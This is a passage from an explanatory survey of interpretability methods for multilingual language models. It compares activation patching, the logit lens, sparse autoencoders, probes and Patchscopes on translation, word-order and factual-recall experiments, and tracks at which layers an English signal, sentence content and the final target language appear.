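Most of the disagreements come from studies that used different models, prompts or layers, so it is hard to tell whether they reflect differences between the tools or between the states. Running all four tools on the same states would help distinguish these explanations, but no published study appears to have done this. *Language Defaults Before Content* (Qian and Scherrer) comes closest, using activation patching, the logit lens and sparse autoencoders on the same translation prompts.

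### Four donors for one failed translation

Qian and Scherrer mainly used the 34-layer Gemma-3-4B, in a version not trained to follow instructions. They looked for sentences that Gemma translates well in one direction and badly in another, for example well from Chinese into English but badly into Norwegian Nynorsk. Each prompt contains five example translations, the sentence, and finally the name of the target language followed by a colon. They copied the state at this colon from the successful run into the failing one, at one layer at a time and only for the first generated token.

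They did this for 22 pairs of translation directions. In 15 pairs, the target languages differ. In the other seven, both directions share a target language, so a patch can improve the translation but not change its language.

A patch could work because the state carries the meaning of the sentence, or because it carries something more general, such as an instruction to write in English. To separate these, the researchers compared four donor states:

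| Donor | What enters the failing run | What a success would show |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | the state from the successful translation of the same sentence | the state carries something useful, either content or a general signal |
| Shuffled | the state from the successful translation of another sentence | the effect doesn't need this sentence's content |
| Mean | the average of all successful states, scaled to their usual length | the effect comes from what successful runs have in common |
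| Mean difference | the failing run's own state, plus the average successful state minus the average failing state | adding a single fixed vector is enough |

### Three stages in Gemma

In six of the 15 pairs with different target languages, the successful direction is into English. The table gives the gain in chrF++, a score from 0 to 100 for how much the output overlaps with a reference translation, in this case the English one:

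| Donor | Patch at layer 15 | Patch at layer 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | 8.0 | 28.5 |
| Shuffled | 7.8 | 28.5 |
| Mean | 5.8 | 31.8 |
| Mean difference | 6.7 | 29.4 |

Before layer 15, every donor gained less than 2 points. At layer 16, a state from an unrelated sentence worked exactly as well as the matching one, and 68% to 94% of outputs were in English, depending on the pair. The state at this layer therefore pushes the output towards English in general, and the sentence it came from makes no measurable difference.

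Content appears in the state one layer later, at layer 17, where the matched donor gains 36.1 points and the shuffled donor gains 31.8. In the seven pairs with a shared target language, the matched donor improves the translation by 1.8 points and the shuffled donor makes it 2.4 points worse. You'd expect this harm if the state now carries the wrong sentence's content.

Qian and Scherrer repeated the test on multiple-choice reading comprehension, using nine language pairs and questions that Gemma answered correctly in one language but not the other. With the matched donor, accuracy rose from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17. With the shuffled and mean donors, it stayed at about 25%, which is chance for four options.

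This is good evidence that content arrives at layer 17, because it doesn't depend on any measure of translation quality. The paper also claims that the English signal comes before content in this task, but the evidence for that is weak. The model answers with a letter, which has no language. Accuracy rises from 10% to about 25% with any donor, but the researchers picked questions the model got wrong, so a patch that merely made it guess would have the same effect.

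The last stage appears when patching succeeds in the direction of a language such as Chinese, Hindi or Russian. The output then changes language less often, and mostly at layers 22 to 24. Chinese replaced Khmer in 44% of outputs and Hindi replaced Khmer in 42%, but Swedish replaced Nynorsk in only 12% and Russian replaced Ukrainian in 8%. The last two figures represent only about 18 and 12 sentences, so patching alone gives rather weak evidence of the layer at which the model chooses between closely related languages.

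The same order appeared in two other models:

| | Gemma-3-4B (34 layers) | Qwen3.5-9B (32 layers) | Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English signal | 16 | 18 | 13 |
| Content | 17 | 19 | 14 |
| Final target language | 24 | 28 | 24 |

In Llama, the switch to English builds gradually over layers 10 to 13, and the matched donor already has a slight lead at layer 13, so the first two stages are less distinct than in Gemma.

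### The logit lens on the same prompts

Qian and Scherrer applied the logit lens to the states they had patched and added up the probability of each of three groups of tokens: those in a particular script, those with letters that only one of two related languages uses, and English function words.

The lens and patching agree closely on the last stage. When Gemma translates from English into Russian, Cyrillic tokens get at most 10% of the lens's probability through layer 23, then 38% at layer 24 and 97% at layer 33. In translations into Chinese, the probability of Chinese characters rises at the same layer. The letters that distinguish related languages also separate starting at layer 24.

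The tools agree less well on the English signal. For English into Nynorsk, the share of tokens in Latin script rises from about 50% at layer 15 to 56% at layer 16 and 81% at layer 17, which roughly fits the patching result. But English function words have only 1.2% of the probability at layer 16, peak at 47% at layer 22 and fall to 3% by layer 33. Using the highest lens reading to locate the English signal would place it six layers later than patching does.

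Both tools may be right despite this lag. As in the "libro" example, the layers after the patch can turn a push towards a language into words, and the lens skips those layers. The lens count here also includes only function words, so it would miss an English noun.

### Is the early English signal a default?

Qian and Scherrer call the early signal a default, meaning that the model starts from English whatever language the prompt requests. In one place, they describe the default more broadly, as English and other well-resourced languages in Latin script. Patching alone doesn't establish a default to English, because the donor prompts in all six of those pairs asked for English, and the state may simply carry that instruction. The lens does show English words when the target is Nynorsk, but they could also come from the sentence to translate, which was in English.

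Removing the language signal gives more direct evidence. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) searched each layer for a direction that separates English from Chinese states, and set each state's position along that direction to the average of the two languages. At the last layer of Qwen3.5-2B, this cut the share of Chinese characters in replies to Chinese prompts from 89% to 18%, and the model mostly wrote English instead. In Llama-3.2-1B, the share fell from 93% to 26%.

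This resembles the invented two-word model, where a state with a language coordinate of zero, which favours neither language, still gives "flower" a higher score than 花. The same removal in Qwen's early and middle layers changed nothing, perhaps because later layers write the language signal again. Steering at the last layer often made the model repeat itself, so that layer is easy to disrupt and the result there needs some caution.

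### What the sparse autoencoder adds

Gemma's SAEs rebuild these states with a relative fidelity of at least 0.90, so Qian and Scherrer could check whether a few features carry the language signals. They took the mean difference vector, which had switched the output to English by itself, and calculated how much of it the 50 most relevant features could rebuild:

> R² = 1 − (squared length of what the features can't rebuild) / (squared length of the vector)

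R² was 0.80 at layer 13, 0.48 at layer 15, 0.54 at layer 16 and 0.76 at layer 17. The features therefore describe the English signal worst at the layers where it takes effect. Using 100 features instead of 50 raised R² at layer 15 only from 0.48 to 0.54.

The researchers also chose three to seven features per layer that clearly responded to the languages involved. They removed the features of the failing direction, added those of the successful one, or did both. None of this changed the output language. Between 0% and 5% of outputs were in English, as they were without intervention, whereas with the matched, mean and mean difference donors, 76% to 97% were in English. Using larger sets of up to 100 features and four times the strength made no difference.

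Someone who looked only at the features would miss a signal that adding a single vector can reveal. Another set of features might still carry that signal, because the result depends on the dictionary and on how the researchers chose features from it. *Multilingual Steering by Design* did steer the output language through SAEs, using differences in average feature strengths instead of a handful of selected features.

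The result was the reverse for closely related languages. At layers 24 and 25, fifty SAE features rebuilt 91% to 95% of the difference between Nynorsk and Swedish or between Ukrainian and Russian, but changing the features the researchers identified didn't change the output language. So a clear feature with a fitting label isn't enough to show that the model uses it at that position.

The SAE did not cause this failure. Copying the whole state changed the language in only 6% to 7% of outputs, compared with 0% to 3% without a patch, so the features had almost no effect to reproduce. When the donor's target was English, a patch at the same layer switched 76% of outputs. One possible reason for the difference is that Swedish and Nynorsk sentences can begin with the same word. The patch directly affects only the first token, and for later tokens the model can attend to the five examples in the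 original target language. Qian and Scherrer acknowledge that other positions may carry the signal.

The SAE results agree with the patching results on content. The researchers divided the features of each successful state into those active on at least 90% of the pair's prompts and those specific to fewer sentences. Removing the sentence-specific features improved the patch by 4.6 points at layer 16, but made it 3.6 points worse at layer 17 and 18.5 points worse at layer 28. These features only interfere before layer 17, and from that layer on they carry something the translation needs. Removing the same amount of randomly chosen features did more damage at every layer, so the effect depends on which features are removed.

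These feature results come mainly from Gemma. The selected features also failed to switch Qwen's output to English, but Qwen's SAEs reconstruct the states too poorly to repeat the test of sentence-specific features. Llama's SAEs reconstruct them even worse.

### English words in French order

Languages also differ in word order, which gives the logit lens and patching something else to agree or disagree about. In *Separating Syntax from Language*, one prompt asks a model to translate "I saw the green car" into French and stops after "J'ai vu la". The next word should be "voiture" (car), because this adjective follows the noun in French. Another prompt asks for "I saw the red chair" in Dutch, where the adjective comes first. Patching states from the Dutch prompt into the French one changes Llama 3 8B's next word in steps:

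| Layer of the patch | Next word | Taken from the Dutch prompt |
|---|---|---|
| before 14 | voiture (French, "car") | nothing |
| from 14 | verte (French, "green") | word order |
| from 17 | groene (Dutch, "green") | word order and language |
| from 19 | rode (Dutch, "red") | word order, language and content |

"Verte" is the most informative answer. It is still French and describes the green car, but the model has put the adjective first, as Dutch requires.

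The study tested three models on three kinds of word order and found this sequence in eight of the nine combinations. In the ninth, the new word order and the new language appeared at the same layer in Llama 3. The count makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Patching raised the probability of answers like "verte" by at most two percentage points in mGPT, a small model with balanced multilingual training, and by five to ten points in the other two models. The study also ranks the stages by the layer where each answer gains the most. An answer taken entirely from the source prompt will necessarily gain in late layers, because a patch there replaces nearly the whole prediction.

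The logit lens supports the sequence in Llama 3 and Aya Expanse. When Llama 3 translates the German for "I saw the red apple" into French, "apple" is more probable than "red" in its middle layers, which matches "pomme rouge". When it translates from French into German, "red" is more probable. The English words therefore follow the word order of the target language. When the researchers patched the layer 14 state from a prompt that asks for French into one that asks for German, the lens showed the English noun becoming more probable in the middle layers. Both tools therefore seem to detect the same change.

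This is evidence against one version of the English pivot, in which the model composes an English sentence and then translates it word by word. Such a model would reach "red" before "apple" in both directions. The study concludes that English serves as an anchor for concepts but not for syntax. It's still unclear whether "apple" in the lens is an English word or a concept whose nearest token is English. The lens shows no English in mGPT, but patching changes the language before the content there too, so that order doesn't depend on English.

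In Llama 3, a single attention head in layer 14 strongly affects word order. When the researchers replaced its output with the average for another target language, the prediction shifted slightly if that language had a different word order, and hardly at all if it had the same one. Comparing vectors alone would not have revealed this pattern, because the average outputs for languages with the same word order were no more alike than those for languages with different word orders.

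### Language before content, or after?

The three stages explain part of the apparent conflict between the translation and factual recall results. "Language" can mean an early push towards English, which comes before the content, or the later choice of a specific language, which comes after it. Patching from English prompts will show the language arriving first. The factual recall study patched from English prompts and found that English reached the last token before the answer did.

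Dumas and colleagues also found that the language appeared at earlier layers than the concept, but their source prompts asked for Italian. This fits if Italian takes effect early, like other well-resourced languages in Latin script. Srivastav found a similar difference when steering English prompts in Qwen3.5-2B. Steering to Spanish was possible at layers 5 to 7 and 17 to 21, while steering to Chinese worked best at layers 17 to 23 of 24. But the smaller Llama could also switch to Chinese at layers 4 to 6, so Chinese doesn't always take effect late.

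The word order study is harder to reconcile with the idea that content comes before the final language. Its source prompts for noun phrases specify German, Dutch, Russian or Chinese as the output language, and on average the language still changes before the content. German and Dutch may account for most of that average. The measurements also differ, because the word order study tracks the probability of a single next word, whereas Qian and Scherrer count a change only once the output as a whole has switched language. An instruction to write Russian could raise the probability of a Russian word well before it can switch the whole sentence to Russian.

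The three stages also don't explain why the relation, such as "capital of", arrives before the language in factual recall. Qian and Scherrer's translation prompts and those of Dumas and colleagues all share the instruction to translate, so they can't show when that instruction arrives. Repeating Dumas and colleagues' experiment in reverse, with Chinese as the source prompt's output language and Italian as the target prompt's, would test the three stages more directly. If they are right, the concept should change before the language does.

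### Probes against lenses

Qian and Scherrer didn't train a probe on their states, but Bayazit and colleagues compared their nonlinear probe with lenses on identical states, in several models and up to 27 languages. The tuned lens mostly agreed with the probe, and favoured the languages of the task more than the logit lens did. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because training pulls the tuned lens towards the final answer, and He and colleagues have shown that the language a fitted lens outputs can depend on the corpus used to fit it.

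The logit lens results also depended on the scoring method. They showed more English when the researchers let the model continue freely from a middle layer and identified the language of the resulting text than when they compared a fixed list of translations. The probe doesn't always assign states to the language of the task either. In part of Aya-23's network, it assigned many states to English, although no prompts were in English.

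Further training doesn't make the tools agree. Bayazit and colleagues compared checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B and Apertus-8B from about 210 billion to 4 trillion training tokens, and the probe and the lens rarely gave the same leading language at any stage.

The gap between what a probe decodes and what affects the output also appears outside language identification. Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs*, trained linear probes to distinguish correct from stereotyped answers in English, Spanish, Dutch and Turkish. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probes did best at layer 15, but the estimated effect on the output was greatest at the final layer. The distance between these two peaks was 53% of the network's depth, compared with 48% in Gemma-2-9B and 36% in Qwen3-8B.

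Part of this gap is expected, because no later layers can weaken a change made at the last layer. The two measurements also used different states, since the probes read an average over the whole text, including an answer the researchers had added. Like Jiang's removal tests, this result is a reason not to choose a layer by probe accuracy, but it doesn't show that the information has no effect at layer 15.

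### Four readings of "fleur"

These comparisons don't include Patchscopes. Kim, Choe and colleagues (2026), in *Bridge Routing Heads*, used one on Llama 3.1 70B as it answered a question in Korean about the capital of the tennis player Rod Laver's country. They patched a state into the English entity description prompt, and the model began to describe Australia, the intermediate step, in English. This is evidence that the model took that step, but it doesn't show in which language, because all the example descriptions in the prompt were also in English and the Korean question contained Laver's name in Latin letters.

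The table compares the four tools on a prompt that asks for the Chinese translation of "fleur". The state is at the final quotation mark, in a middle layer of Llama-2, after information about both the language and the concept has reached that position. The logit lens entry in the last row follows Wendler and colleagues' results. The other three entries are inferences that nobody seems to have tested together.

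| | Logit lens | Patchscope | Linear probe | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input needed | the state and the model's own output step | the state, a target prompt and a target layer | many labelled states | a large training corpus, then labels for the features |
| Form of answer | a ranking of tokens | generated text | one label from a fixed list | a list of active features with strengths |
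| What it can miss | anything with little direct effect on token scores | whatever the target prompt doesn't ask for | properties without labels, or in nonlinear form | whatever falls into the reconstruction error |
| What it can wrongly suggest | a language, because some token must come first | facts or a language supplied by the reader | a property, when it detects only a correlate | a concept, when the label doesn't fit |
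| Reading for "fleur" | "flower" above 花 (observed) | 花, even with English examples (inference) | "Chinese", if its labels are requested languages (inference) | features for flowers and for Chinese output, if the dictionary has them (inference) |

The Patchscope entry is based on Dumas and colleagues' Italian example, where the answer stayed in Italian although the identity prompt used English words. This entry is the least certain because the patched state may be unlike the model's normal inputs, a limitation that *Understanding AI from the Inside* stresses. The probe's output depends on its training. A probe trained to identify the language of ordinary text might output "French" or "Chinese", because the prompt contains both.

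The invented state (0, 3, 4) could produce all of these readings, even though they look contradictory. The lens ranks "flower" first, a probe or an SAE can read the instruction from the third coordinate, and the layers after a patch can use that instruction to produce 花. The tools would disagree about the state itself if, for example, the probe still gave "Chinese" but the Patchscope returned "flower" even with Chinese words in its target prompt.
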